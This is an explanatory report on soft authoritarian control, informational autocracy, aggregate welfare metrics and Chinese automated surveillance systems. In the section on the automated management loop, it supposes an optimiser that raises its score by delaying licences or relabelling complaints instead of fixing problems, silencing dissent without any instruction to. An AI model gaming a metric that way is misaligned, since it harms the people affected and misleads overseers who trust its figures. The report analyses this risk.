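# Soft Authoritarian Control Through Automated Social Management, and Why Aggregate Welfare Metrics Can Miss It

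## What soft authoritarian control and aggregate welfare metrics are

Soft authoritarian control is rule that prevents effective opposition mainly by shaping information, incentives and options, while open force stays rare or hidden. Governments practised it by controlling licences, jobs and newspapers long before they had computers. Automated social management is the use of software to monitor a population, classify people and events, and choose or trigger official responses. An aggregate welfare metric is a single number that summarises how well a population is doing, such as its mean life satisfaction.

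When a government uses software to steer people and judges the result by aggregate welfare metrics, a dissenting group may lose its voice or its place in the community while the metrics hold steady or improve. A dissenting group here means people who oppose the authorities or their policies, or whom the authorities treat as opponents.

### Force in reserve

Open repression deters opposition through visible punishment, as when officials jail, beat or kill opponents. Soft control uses less of this punishment but rarely avoids it entirely, so it is "non-coercive" only to a degree.

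Singapore, which the People's Action Party has governed since 1959, shows how a government can move along that scale. *Calibrated coercion and the maintenance of hegemony in Singapore* (Cherian George, 2005) traces the government's handling of the press. In May 1971 the government detained four senior executives of the Chinese-language newspaper *Nanyang Siang Pau* under the Internal Security Act, which allows detention without trial, and withdrew the licence of the ten-month-old *Singapore Herald*. The government prevailed, but students and other readers joined a campaign to save the *Herald*, and some foreign businessmen worried about arbitrary interference in private companies.

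In 1974, a new press law required newspaper companies to list on the stock market and to create management shares, with 200 times the votes of ordinary shares, for government nominees such as banks and other establishment figures. The government could now influence boards and senior editorial appointments without owning the papers or brutalising journalists. By 2005, George reports, critics blamed the press itself more than the laws governing it. He calls this method calibrated coercion. *Consolidating authoritarian rule*, the journal version of his argument, describes it as repressing challengers with as little political damage to the government as possible. The Internal Security Act remained in force as a reserve power, and the state had held one alleged communist, Chia Thye Poh, for more than 25 years.

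George attributes the party's long rule as much to sound economic policy and a persuasive story of nation-building as to coercion. He borrows a scale from the political theorist David Held that sorts compliance into seven kinds: coercion, tradition, apathy, pragmatic acquiescence, instrumental acceptance, normative agreement and ideal normative agreement. He writes that most analysts find all seven in Singapore. A satisfaction survey can miss these differences, because a resident who has given up and one who approves may tick the same box.

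Soft control also differs from totalitarian rule. George, drawing on Hannah Arendt, describes a totalitarian police state as one that rests on terror and eventually turns on its supporters as well as its enemies. Soft control depends on most people carrying on with private life, business and even some public argument. George therefore calls likening Singapore to totalitarian regimes profoundly misleading, because it hides the restraint that made the country's press controls last.

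Soft authoritarian control is harder to distinguish from ordinary democratic government, because elected governments also run advertising campaigns, keep files on citizens, reward some behaviour and fine other behaviour. The difference is whether opponents have a real chance to find out what officials are doing, publish their objections, challenge decisions before an independent court, organise, and vote the government out.

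That test applies to practices as well as to whole regimes. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, look for six features wherever they occur:

- coercive capacity, the executive's monopoly of force and other compulsion
- the erosion of accountability
- symbolic safeguards, which exist on paper without real enforcement
- control of information
- anticipatory repression, which intimidates people before they act
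- boundary control, which shuts particular groups out of political life and rights

They compared six AI systems in six countries, including a licence-plate reader in the United States and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system in China. They found features that enable authoritarian practice under both democratic and autocratic governments. They chose the cases partly because public documents were available in English, and they set aside differences of scale and purpose, so their comparison cannot show how common such practices are or that the six countries are equally unfree. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues also decline to divide regimes into two categories, and they count a Dutch model for scoring welfare fraud and a Danish child-welfare pilot among the failures of democratic safeguards.

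### From Tocqueville to social management

In the part of *Democracy in America* that appeared in 1840, the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville described the kind of oppression he thought democratic nations had to fear. He could not find a name for it, because it was new and the words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit. Later readers call it "soft despotism". He imagined a mild and protective power standing above a crowd of equal, isolated people. It provides for their security, manages their main concerns and covers society with small, uniform rules. It rarely forces anyone to act but constantly restrains them from acting. It is glad for the people to rejoice, "provided they think of nothing but rejoicing", so it would do well on a happiness survey.

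Tocqueville argued that ancient emperors never directed the daily life of every subject, partly because they lacked the information and the administrative machinery. Software supplies much of both. He also thought that the servitude he foresaw could coexist with elections but could never be complete while the press stayed free. The despotism he described differs from the modern concept in that it grows out of equality and the wish for comfort rather than from a ruling party's effort to defeat its rivals.

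The phrase "soft authoritarianism" came into wider use in the 1990s, during a debate over whether prosperous Asian states had to become liberal democracies. *The Asian Values Debate* (1998) traces the debate to Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, who argued that Western ideas of rights and democracy were not universally valid and that a more limited democracy suited societies pursuing rapid growth. He recommended Singapore to China's rulers as a better model than the West. In 1994, the political scientist Denny Roy wrote of a "soft authoritarian challenge" from Singapore and China. Gordon Means (1996) applied the label to Malaysia and Singapore in *Soft Authoritarianism in Malaysia and Singapore*.

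Critics attacked the cultural premise. *The Democracy Debate* describes the Singapore government's case as essentialist and ethnocentric, an inversion of the West's habit of treating Asia as its opposite. Others pointed to institutions. *Southeast Asia* (2012) attributes the stability of Malaysia and Singapore to unusually powerful state institutions, which emerged well before the two countries' authoritarian turns in the 1960s and could equally stabilise a transition to democracy. *Governing as gardening* (Nasir and Turner, 2013) defines soft authoritarianism as a system with minimal components of democracy, such as elections and parties, in which rapid modernisation, state control of the economy and a drive for exports often compromise basic rights. That definition describes a type of state, whereas this report uses the term more broadly for a method of control that can appear in several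 types of state. A later theory, informational autocracy, also focuses on a method of control, in which a regime survives by convincing the public that its leader is competent.

China's ruling Communist Party has its own term, "social management", which the China analyst Samantha Hoffman (2017), in *Programming China*, describes as a cycle of shaping, managing and responding through which the Party governs both society and itself. It is rooted in Mao Zedong's "mass line", in which leaders gather the scattered ideas of ordinary people, turn them into a systematic programme, and take it back to the people until they embrace it as their own. Social management ranges from welfare services to emergency response and the prevention of protest. In 2011 the Party made it a key objective of its Five-Year Plan. Under Xi Jinping the usual term became "social governance", but the meaning did not change.

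Hoffman finds a Chinese Communist Party theorist connecting social management with automation as early as 1977, and President Jiang Zemin calling in 1995 for faster automation of "economic and social management". Hoffman (2017), in *Managing the State*, identifies two attempts to automate social management. Grid management, which began in cities such as Shanghai in 2001 and 2002, divides a city into small areas and assigns each one managers who collect data and try to settle problems early. The social credit system monitors and rates behaviour. It draws people in through conveniences such as electronic payment, and pushes them to censor themselves by threatening consequences for them and their personal networks. Offering such conveniences is a form of co-optation, which means winning the compliance of possible opponents with money, posts or services.

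To explain how the parts fit together, Hoffman compares the system with "autonomic computing", IBM's 2001 vision of computers that manage themselves. Such a computer monitors its surroundings, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it, using stored knowledge throughout. It can have faults as long as none brings down the whole system. The comparison is Hoffman's own, and much of her evidence consists of plans, speeches and Party journals, which are better evidence of what leaders wanted than of what local offices achieved. She acknowledges that security agencies work apart from one another, that officials can turn the tools on rivals inside the Party, and that even successful automation would leave the leadership dependent on propaganda and anti-corruption drives. In her account soft and hard methods constantly act together, and she does not call the system soft. MERICS, the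 research institute that published *Programming China*, has since described Xi using his third term to extend the Party's presence at the grassroots, which suggests that software has not replaced local cadres.

### What the numbers count

Aggregate welfare metrics are ordinary tools, and a government that used none would know very little about its people. Three everyday examples show how they work:

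| Metric | How officials calculate it | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean satisfaction | Add the ratings that people give their lives, say from 0 to 10, and divide by the number who answered | People answer frankly, and the sample includes everyone who matters |
| Income per head | Divide the total income of a place by its number of residents | Income is a fair guide to how people live |
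| Complaint resolution rate | Divide the complaints marked as resolved by the complaints on the register | Complaints reach the register, and "resolved" means that somebody fixed the problem |

Satisfaction surveys assume that people answer frankly, which is a large assumption where criticism carries risks. Preference falsification is publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social or political pressure. An adaptive preference is sincere, but it has adjusted to restricted options, so the person reports being content with them. Both raise average reported satisfaction. Income per head does not measure freedom, and any average can rise while a small group suffers if enough other people gain.

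The problem gets worse when officials' careers depend on the figures. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. People under pressure to raise the number find ways to raise it without improving what it was meant to measure. For example, a clerk whose bonus depends on the complaint resolution rate can save time by marking a complaint about drains as resolved without fixing the drains.

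### The loop, and the ways out of the record

Automated social management joins these pieces into a loop of four steps. First, a system measures the population through complaint lines, surveys, cameras or payment records. Second, it classifies people and events, for example by marking one caller as a routine case and another as a likely protest organiser. At this step the authorities face the calibration dilemma, the choice between flagging too many innocent people and missing real opponents. Third, the system intervenes, or prompts an official to do so, with a repair, a subsidy, a warning visit or a delayed permit. Finally, its operators score the system on measurements taken after the intervention.

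That last step is weak because an intervention can change the measurements without improving anyone's life. Suppose a shopkeeper complains about a polluted canal, and her licence renewal then takes six months. She does not complain again. The next quarter's complaint count falls by one, just as it would have if someone had cleaned the canal.

Dissent can disappear from the record in three ways. Concealment keeps a complaint, event or opinion from the public or from higher officials, such as when a district office holds back a petition addressed to the capital. Reclassification moves a person or complaint into a category that is not counted as dissent or is left out of the metric, such as when a clerk records a protest against an eviction as a "request for housing information". Removal takes people out of the measured population through departure, expulsion, confinement or deregistration.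 If a city expels the families who opposed a demolition, its next survey cannot sample them, and mean satisfaction may rise even if nobody who stayed is more satisfied. This is a composition effect, meaning a change in an average caused by a change in who is counted.

The same clean record could have two quite different causes. Rulers may want dissent hidden and use software to hide it, with the welfare figures as a cover or an advertisement. Or the cause may be an optimiser, a system that selects actions by how much they raise a given score. If delaying licences or relabelling complaints raises the score with less effort than cleaning canals, an optimiser that searches widely enough may do that instead, even if nobody told it to silence anyone. An investigator could hope to find orders, budgets or witnesses if rulers were responsible, but with an optimiser there may be only a target that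 looked harmless when somebody wrote it down.

The parts of this arrangement are documented to varying degrees. George records controls under which little force was visible, Hoffman traces a long official effort to automate social management, and Sania and colleagues describe AI systems with authoritarian features under several kinds of government. The whole arrangement is a projection, because no known case has combined all the parts under one autonomous optimiser. The fear that it would end in lock-in, in which a regime or set of values becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time, is even more speculative.

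## How rulers keep power with little visible force

A ruler who governs badly has to stop people from removing him, and in the twentieth century the usual method was fear. In *How Modern Dictators Survive* (2015), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman set out the theory of a quieter method, informational autocracy. The ruler persuades people, rightly or wrongly, that he is good at the job, so most of them never want to rebel. Their examples include Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore, Alberto Fujimori's Peru, Viktor Orbán's Hungary and Vladimir Putin's Russia. The theory explains why good news about living standards matters so much to such a government and what it might want from software, although the method does not require software.

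### The leader's budget

The theory takes the form of a mathematical model with a leader, a small informed elite and a large general public. The leader is either competent or incompetent, and competence means the ability to promote economic growth, or at least not to undermine it, and to defend the country. He and the elite know which he is. The public starts with an estimate, say a 50% chance that he is competent, and expects the same of anyone who might replace him. Each period then takes five steps:

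1. The country has a good or a bad economic year. Good years come more often under a competent leader. The elite sees the true output, but the public does not.
2. The leader divides the output among the public's living standards, propaganda, censorship and payments to the elite.
3. Each group in the elite either takes the payment and keeps quiet or tells the public that the leader is incompetent. Censorship blocks some of these messages.
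4. The public looks at its own living standards, the propaganda and any criticism that got through, and revises its estimate.
5. If the estimate is now too low, the public revolts.

Because a revolt would bring losses, the public will tolerate a leader it considers somewhat less likely to be competent than a replacement. The largest gap it will accept equals the losses from a revolt divided by the benefit of having a competent leader. If a replacement has a 50% chance of being competent and the losses equal one-tenth of that benefit, the public tolerates the leader as long as it thinks the leader's chance of being competent is above 40%.

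The leader can also spend money on police, who make an uprising more dangerous for those who take part. The basic budget equation does not include this spending. Guriev and Treisman find that, unless force is very cost-effective, a leader uses it against the public only after propaganda, censorship and co-optation have failed.

Spending on manipulation lowers living standards, which the public can see. A competent leader can prove his competence without spending anything, so he doesn't manipulate. An incompetent leader can afford manipulation only after a good year, when he spends the surplus on it and leaves the public with the living standards of a bad year. The public then cannot tell him from a competent leader who had bad luck.

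Suppose a leader has a surplus of 6 units, and fully convincing propaganda and complete censorship would each cost 10. If he combines propaganda with censorship, he does best by spending 3 units on each. Each then succeeds with probability 0.3, and he needs both to succeed, so he survives with probability 0.09. Now suppose he pays off the elite instead of censoring, and their silence costs two and a half times as much as he spends on propaganda. He spends about 1.7 units on propaganda and 4.3 on the elite, and survives with probability 0.17.

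Guriev and Treisman show that co-optation gives a leader better odds of keeping power than censorship does when both are possible. He cannot always switch to it, because elite groups that expect one another to speak out may demand so much that censorship remains his better option. They use this result to explain why similar dictatorships behave differently. In 2013, for example, Iran had the strictest limits on internet content in the world, while Morocco, whose monarchy has long preferred patronage, had some of the loosest.

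### What citizens learn from silence

In the model, a critical message that reaches the public proves conclusively that the leader is incompetent. Real journalists make mistakes, so this invented example allows for some. Suppose citizens think there is a 50% chance that their leader is competent. Free media would report a serious failure with probability 0.8 under an incompetent leader and 0.1 under a competent one. The probability of no report is therefore 0.2 under an incompetent leader and 0.9 under a competent one. If no report appears, citizens' belief that their leader is competent rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%.

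Now suppose an incompetent leader censors the media, so that a report appears with probability only 0.2, and citizens know this. Silence has become likely under either kind of leader and tells them very little:

| | Chance of silence, competent leader | Chance of silence, incompetent leader | Belief in competence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free media | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Censorship that citizens know about | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |

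The censorship still works, because a belief of 53% is safely above the 40% line and the chance that an incompetent leader faces a damaging report has fallen from 80% to 20%. He does better still if citizens do not know about the censor, because they then treat the silence as they would under a free press and their belief rises to 82%. Guriev and Treisman cite supporting research on China by the political scientist Margaret Roberts. She found that internet users who noticed censorship searched harder for the topic and thought worse of the government, whereas technical friction that slowed their access had no such effect.

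A similar calculation shows how a leader can gain standing while living standards fall. If the public sees a poor year, convincing propaganda and no criticism, either a competent leader had bad luck, or an incompetent one had good luck and spent the proceeds on hiding his incompetence. Suppose competent leaders have bad years with probability 0.2, while incompetent leaders have good years with probability 0.4 and then succeed in hiding their incompetence with probability 0.17. The public would see such a year with probability 0.2 under a competent leader and about 0.07 under an incompetent one. People who were 50% confident that their leader was competent would therefore become about 75% confident after one such year and about 90% confident after a second.

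A leader gains standing after a quiet year because most incompetent leaders would have fallen by then. If manipulation worked so often that a quiet year more likely meant an incompetent leader was deceiving the public, each quiet year would lower his standing until the public revolted. The public also grows suspicious when good and bad years differ greatly, because a lucky incompetent leader would then have a lot to spend on deceiving it.

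Some approval ratings fit this pattern. In Singapore in 2009, after two years of negative growth, 98% of respondents to the Gallup World Poll approved of the country's leadership. In Russia, approval stayed extremely high in 2015 while output shrank by nearly 4%. Fear of the interviewer could also produce such figures. A team of American political scientists tested for this with list experiments, in which respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. They estimated that Putin's true approval in early 2015 was about 80%. Fear is therefore unlikely to explain most of his support, although people can sincerely approve of a leader because they have heard little against him. Aleksei Chesnakov, a former senior Kremlin official, told Treisman that where the government controls the media, a poll measures only the success of that control.

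### Why violence damages the leader

In this model, a leader turns to force only when his other methods have failed, so visible violence gives citizens reason to conclude that he is incompetent and vulnerable. Using police to intimidate journalists also costs money and takes officers away from solving crimes.

*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman 2019) gives several cases in which violence backfired. In 2000, a tape that seemed to implicate President Leonid Kuchma of Ukraine in the killing of a journalist set off demonstrations that eventually led to the Orange Revolution. The paper also cites a count of 46 violent government responses to unarmed protests between 1989 and 2011 that each caused more than 25 deaths. The crackdown spurred further mobilisation in 30% of these cases and defections from the security forces in 17%. Leaders who avoid violence therefore avoid the risk of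 a backlash, but violence often succeeds, or at least does not backfire openly.

Leaders seem to have understood the risk of using visible force. Lee Kuan Yew recalled telling the Chinese premier Li Peng, after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, how he had dealt with students who occupied schools in Singapore. He had sealed off the area, cut the water and electricity, and warned their parents that dysentery would spread. Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, rejected an aide's suggestion of death threats against a television owner. The government instead stripped the man of his Peruvian citizenship, and he lost control of his station under the rules on foreign ownership of the media.

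Another method is to charge opponents with ordinary crimes. Recent dictators have accused them of corruption, disrupting traffic, stealing street art and illegal elk hunting. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026), a research review, cites two newer studies in which disguising repression was more effective at reducing public support for dissidents.

### The record of killings and prisoners

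If informational autocracy has been replacing rule by fear, violence by dictators should have declined. To test this, Guriev and Treisman assembled data from more than 950 sources on leaders who first came to power after 1945 and then ruled a non-democracy for at least five consecutive years. The data end in 2015. They counted a death as a political killing if state agents killed a non-violent person for political reasons. They included all deaths of political prisoners in custody, even where the authorities blamed natural causes, and left out deaths in two-sided fighting.

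| Share of leaders with | Earlier cohort | Leaders who started in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (started in the 1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the peak year | 59% (started in the 1970s) | 16% |
| More than 100 political prisoners in the peak year | 88% (started in the 1970s) | 44% |
| Allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (started in the 1980s) | 74% |

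The end of civil wars and the shorter time recent leaders have had to commit atrocities do not explain the decline. Guriev and Treisman excluded leaders whose terms overlapped with civil wars or major insurgencies, and kept only those who had served no more than ten years and left office by the end of 2015. Among these leaders, the share with more than 10 killings a year fell from 61% in the 1970s cohort to 17% in the 2000s cohort. There are violent exceptions, such as Syria's Bashar al-Assad, who averaged nearly 1,500 killings a year up to 2015.

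Informational autocrats have reason to hide their violence, so part of the recorded decline could be due to concealment. Guriev and Treisman answer that human rights monitoring and global media have spread, so their sources should record a larger share of recent violence than of older violence, and the true decline may be larger than the recorded one. This answer is more persuasive for killings and mass imprisonment than for quieter punishments. They note that rulers also use house arrest, dismissal from jobs, and the denial of housing, education or travel documents, none of which adds to a count of deaths or prisoners. Their figures are therefore good evidence that dictators killed and jailed fewer people, but weaker evidence that opponents had more freedom.

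The design is also limited because its five-year rule leaves out leaders who fell quickly and its 2015 cut-off leaves out anything the surviving leaders did later.

Guriev and Treisman also compared the words used in broadcast speeches by seven overt dictators, six democratic leaders and five informational autocrats. Words associated with violence made up 1.41% of the overt dictators' speeches, 0.65% of the democrats' and 0.51% of the informational autocrats'. Words about economic performance made up 2.28% of the informational autocrats' speeches and 0.99% of the overt dictators'. The sample is small, and Guriev and Treisman chose four of the five informational autocrats partly for their low levels of repression. Still, the speeches suggest that such leaders base their reputations on the achievements that aggregate welfare metrics record.

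### What educated respondents notice

The theory also implies that the leader should fool the elite less often than the public. Guriev and Treisman tested this with the Gallup World Poll for 2006 to 2017, which surveyed about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries. They used completed higher education as a rough indicator of who belonged to the informed elite, and compared people within the same country and year.

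Where the press was free, educated and less educated respondents gave similar answers when asked whether their media had a lot of freedom. This changed as censorship increased, and in the more censored countries less educated respondents were up to nearly 8 percentage points more likely to call their media free. Similarly, educated respondents approved of their national leadership more than others did in well-established democracies, but less in authoritarian states and flawed democracies.

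Guriev and Treisman checked whether educated people in non-democracies were simply unhappier. Educated respondents reported substantially higher life satisfaction than the rest of the public, just as in democracies. The people most critical of their rulers were thus also more satisfied with their lives, and a government that looked only at mean life satisfaction would have missed their discontent.

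The poll cannot show why educated people approve less. Guriev and Treisman think it is because educated people know more about politics. Educated people might also care more about free speech, or less educated people might be more afraid to criticise the government to a stranger. The gap in perceptions of the media supports Guriev and Treisman's explanation, but fear could have affected those answers too.

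### Whether propaganda replaces repression

In their 2022 book *Spin Dictators*, Guriev and Treisman presented propaganda as largely a substitute for terror. Gitmez and Sonin (2023), in *The Dictator’s Dilemma*, reply that the two reinforce each other. In their model, citizens start with different beliefs about whether the leader is good, and each supports him once her belief reaches a threshold that is the same for everyone. Repression lowers that threshold by making opposition more dangerous. The leader also decides how often the media will call him good when he is bad. If they do so more often, more people hear good news but fewer find it credible.

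Suppose a citizen complies only if she is at least 60% confident that the leader is good, and she starts at 30%. Good news will persuade her to comply only if the media lie about a bad leader no more than about 29% of the time. A leader who punishes more harshly can lie more often, because harsher punishment lowers the threshold for compliance. If the threshold falls to 40%, the media can lie up to about 64% of the time and still persuade her.

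Gitmez and Sonin find a similar result when repression comes before propaganda. If the leader first purges the most sceptical citizens, those who remain trust him more on average, so he can manipulate them more intensively. They also find that sending different messages to different citizens gives the leader no advantage over a single public message. If that holds outside the model, personalised propaganda may add less to a ruler's power than people would expect from how precisely it is targeted.

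The two models differ mainly over what people learn about a leader from his use of violence. In Guriev and Treisman's model, they learn that he has run out of better methods. In Gitmez and Sonin's, punishment makes opposition riskier, but people learn nothing about the leader from it, so it cannot damage his reputation. Both models can be right in different circumstances. A secret beating that becomes public may ruin a leader whom people thought kind. If people already know that protesters go to prison, they learn nothing new about him from the penalty, but it still keeps them at home.

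Recent events partly support the critics. In 2015, Guriev and Treisman named Turkey and Russia as examples of informational autocracy. After the coup attempt of 2016, the Turkish government detained tens of thousands of people, and Guriev and Treisman acknowledged that it might have reverted to overt dictatorship. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, its government closed independent media and intensified its propaganda. It also arrested thousands of opponents or forced them abroad, and opposition politicians received prison terms of 8 to 25 years. In Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko's government arrested more than 30,000 people in the year after the protests of 2020.

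A return to force is consistent with the theory of informational autocracy, in which leaders use force when persuasion fails. But propaganda and repression rose together in Russia, which fits Gitmez and Sonin's account better than the idea that one replaces the other. Russia was also at war, so it is hard to say how much of the change reflects a general rule. Soft control may be a stage that some regimes pass through while the economy and the news are favourable.

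How rulers keep power may also depend on the makeup of society. Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin (2025), in *Propaganda and Repression in Diverse Societies*, argue that propaganda works less well where citizens differ more, so the regime relies more on repression and can benefit from reducing diversity. Guriev and Treisman (2020), in *A theory of informational autocracy*, find that informational autocracy replaces violent dictatorship once the informed elite is large enough, and gives way to democracy when the elite becomes too large to bribe or censor.

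### Whether better information makes rule softer

Rulers lack information too. Citizens who fear punishment hide their opinions, so a dictator cannot easily tell committed opponents from people who are only mildly dissatisfied. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that this ignorance has protected citizens and that digital surveillance removes the protection.

Xu divides a regime's potential opponents into radicals and moderates, and assumes that a successful protest needs both. In a hypothetical county with 1,000 discontented residents, 20 are radicals. If the police cannot identify them, most arrests would be of the wrong people, so the county government builds a clinic instead. This satisfies enough moderates to leave the radicals without a following. If a new database then identifies 15 of the radicals, detaining them costs less than running the clinic. The government therefore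 detains them, which leaves the moderates without organisers, and closes the clinic for all residents.

To test this argument, Xu studied China's Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance system that the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998 and the central government began funding in 2001. The first phase consisted mainly of population databases, identity tracking and internet surveillance, and the second added street cameras. Because counties completed the system at different times, Xu could use difference-in-differences, comparing changes in counties that had completed it with changes over the same period in counties that had not.

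After a county completed the system, its government spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and spent less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods. The main alternative explanation is that counties expecting unrest installed the system earlier and would have made more arrests anyway. The results held when Xu accounted for earlier levels of repression and matched similar counties. However, they come from one country, and the databases and cameras studied mostly predate newer systems for facial recognition and automated analysis. Xu also limits the theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on resource wealth.

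Such rule is softer for some people than for others. Xu cites research on communist Bulgaria, where the security service collected detailed information on citizens and moved from mass repression to surveillance and targeted repression. An ordinary resident of such a state has less reason to fear arbitrary arrest, but an identified opponent has more to fear. Xu's evidence from China suggests that such rule also harms the wider population by worsening public services. If a government uses surveillance to save money on clinics, measures of health or income may eventually reflect the loss, but they would not show that repression had made the saving possible.

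China's national record is also evidence against a simple shift towards softer control. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* (Deng, Demes and Chen) describes mass surveillance and the suppression of civil rights increasing together between Xi's rise to power in 2012 and the outbreak of COVID-19 in 2020. Better technology alone does not explain that increase, because the country's leadership changed at the same time.

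Surveillance can also let a government censor more heavily at less risk to itself. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues show in *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* that censorship makes propaganda more persuasive but blocks information that would help the government decide whether to repress. A government that watches people directly could recover some of that information without letting the public have it.

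But surveillance can also provoke people. In Nandong's model in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, so surveillance can create a climate of fear. When citizens have public information of their own, however, surveillance gives them an opportunity to coordinate and can increase dissent. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, accepts that digital surveillance can chill speech and expose opponents in the short run, but disputes that AI lets rulers predict and pre-empt dissent on a large scale. It describes a cycle in which governments tighten control and then abruptly loosen it, with China as the main example.

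## How automated systems sort and steer a population

The value of surveillance to a government depends on what officials can do with the data. In an automated system, they collect data, link each person's records, estimate the risk that person poses, compare the estimate with a threshold, and respond. The response may be a home visit, a benefit, a lost privilege, a travel restriction or an arrest.

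One Chinese patent covers most of this sequence for petitioners, people who ask the authorities to correct a wrong that an official or another resident has done to them. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes it along with a series of similar patents. Inventors at the Southwestern University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing propose placing cameras and sensors where petitioners meet officials. Software would look for heightened emotion in faces and voices and alert the police. It would also classify petitioners as high risk on the basis of "life observations", which include:

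- posting inflammatory comments online more than three times in a month
- having no steady work for over a year, or no social security
- being homeless
- staying indoors for seven days or longer

Officials could cause some of these conditions themselves. If a city demolishes a woman's home and she petitions for compensation, she may count as high risk because she is homeless.

A patent shows only what its inventors hope to build, and China Media Project leaves open whether the authorities will fully deploy these systems. There is better evidence for parts of the sequence.

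### Collecting and joining records

Much of the data comes from people, including China's grid workers, who each watch over a small area and upload reports to local authorities in real time through an app. Thornton (2025) describes Beijing pressing local governments to bring police and grid workers closer together under the "Fengqiao Experience", an updated Mao-era model for containing social conflict. This followed a rise in indiscriminate attacks on the public, which made 2024 the bloodiest year on record. Grid workers therefore look for possible attackers as well as possible protesters, and the same report may serve both purposes.

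City platforms add data from machines. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes one in Shanghai's Pudong district. The Pudong "City Brain", which began operating in 2018, tracks 150 "vital signs", such as emergency calls, park visitor numbers and breaches of waste rules. Western media reported in 2021 that it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras. Townships have their own platforms beneath it, and communities and villages have smaller ones beneath those.

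A 2023 procurement document describes the platform ordered by one township, Zhangjiang. The town's data sources included street cameras, home security equipment, water-quality monitors and door sensors for epidemic isolation. The town wanted its supplier, ultimately the technology company Baidu, to detect illegally parked vehicles and to raise an alarm when crowds gathered, but did not specify which crowds. The platform could pass these alarms up to the City Brain. The town also expected the software to enforce rules on parking and street vending automatically, which it called a "contactless, and kind governance method". The document is good evidence of what officials ordered, but Ryan and colleagues could not establish what automatic enforcement looks like in practice.

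The same infrastructure supports street cleaning and policing. A Shanghai news outlet reported in 2019 that the City Brain shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police.

To learn about a person from such data, software has to match records through an identity number, a phone, a licence plate or a face. Jamestown Foundation's *Behind the Golden Shield* describes the Golden Shield Project, which Xu studied, as an attempt to link nationwide surveillance with personal information in public records. Newer patents go further. In one, a state-owned laboratory in Henan proposes to combine social media, government records and video to track "focus groups" that include migrant workers and parolees. In another, a telecoms company in Zhejiang proposes to predict residents' behaviour from the locations of their phones.

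Matching also spreads errors. If a son goes to a protest with a phone registered to his father, the father may be recorded as having attended.

### From a score to a response

The best evidence that officials act on such scores comes from criminal justice. In 2019, Shanghai launched the 206 System, developed by the AI company iFlytek. It combines data from police, prosecutors and courts to assess how dangerous a suspect is to society. Prosecutors and judges can use the assessment when deciding on an arrest or a suspended sentence. Ryan and colleagues cite two academics with insider access to the system and data from 2018 to 2021, who confirmed that decisions on detention, bail and surveillance at home drew on more than 50 formal and informal variables.

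In Xinjiang, early versions of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, and police had orders to follow the platform without question.

The alert can also depend on who a person is. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* describes a January 2022 tender from the Hangzhou police's counter-terrorism department for a system costing about $85,000. The plans included tracking Uyghur students and raising alerts about "abnormal behavior". Under such a design, the same behaviour could trigger an alert for a Uyghur student but not for a non-Uyghur classmate.

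Official accounts of the response favour stories of quick arrests, which leave out the false matches. In 2020 the newspaper of the Ministry of Public Security described how a Hangzhou police platform matched a man on the street with a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. *Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage, 2024) quotes a 2017 magazine article that compared 50,000 cameras to "sleepless police officers".

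Officials can also use software to restrict people without arresting them. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' pandemic health codes red to stop them travelling to protest. Milder responses, such as a visit from a grid worker or a delayed permit, are harder to trace because they seldom produce a court file or a news story. As a result, the public record probably makes automated systems look more dependent on arrests than they are.

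### What Chinese security agencies expect from AI

RAND's *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (2026) examines "intelligentization", Chinese agencies' term for integrating artificial intelligence into internal security work. In it, Jake Rinaldi and Shanshan Mei draw on Chinese-language journals published by the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of State Security and the paramilitary People's Armed Police, as well as planning documents and writings from the academies that train security forces. They chose these sources for their relevance and used them to reconstruct how security professionals understand the technology. The sources are less useful for judging how well it works, because the people who wrote them belong to the agencies adopting it.

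Rinaldi and Mei describe intelligentization as a way to work around the divisions between China's security bodies. Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security, but police, intelligence, paramilitary and disciplinary bodies remain separate. Shared platforms should let the central leadership see more and intervene earlier without reorganising those bodies. The Chinese sources describe platforms that monitor sensitive individuals and their networks, flag possible unrest and detect corruption, so officials are also under surveillance.

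The Ministry of Public Security has built the most extensive systems, including profiles of the whole population, while other agencies have narrower tools for their own work. Local governments were installing new AI systems as Beijing pushed police towards predictive policing, according to a *Financial Times* analysis of more than a dozen procurement documents, relayed in OODA Loop's *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*.

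RAND's researchers conclude that these platforms shift the weaknesses of internal security rather than eliminate them. If agencies all rely on one platform, its failure can affect all of them. Acting before anything has happened produces more false alarms. Local officials also still have strong incentives to manipulate the data. A district chief whose promotion depends on calm streets can leave a strike out of the database, and a better algorithm in Beijing will then assign a higher probability to the false conclusion that the district is calm.

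### What language models add

Earlier systems mostly recognised things such as faces or crowds. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, can also read reports and posts, summarise them and draft a file on a person. Ryan and colleagues think these models are probably most useful to city platforms for handling large amounts of data and guiding officials to act quickly. They say these uses are still at an early stage.

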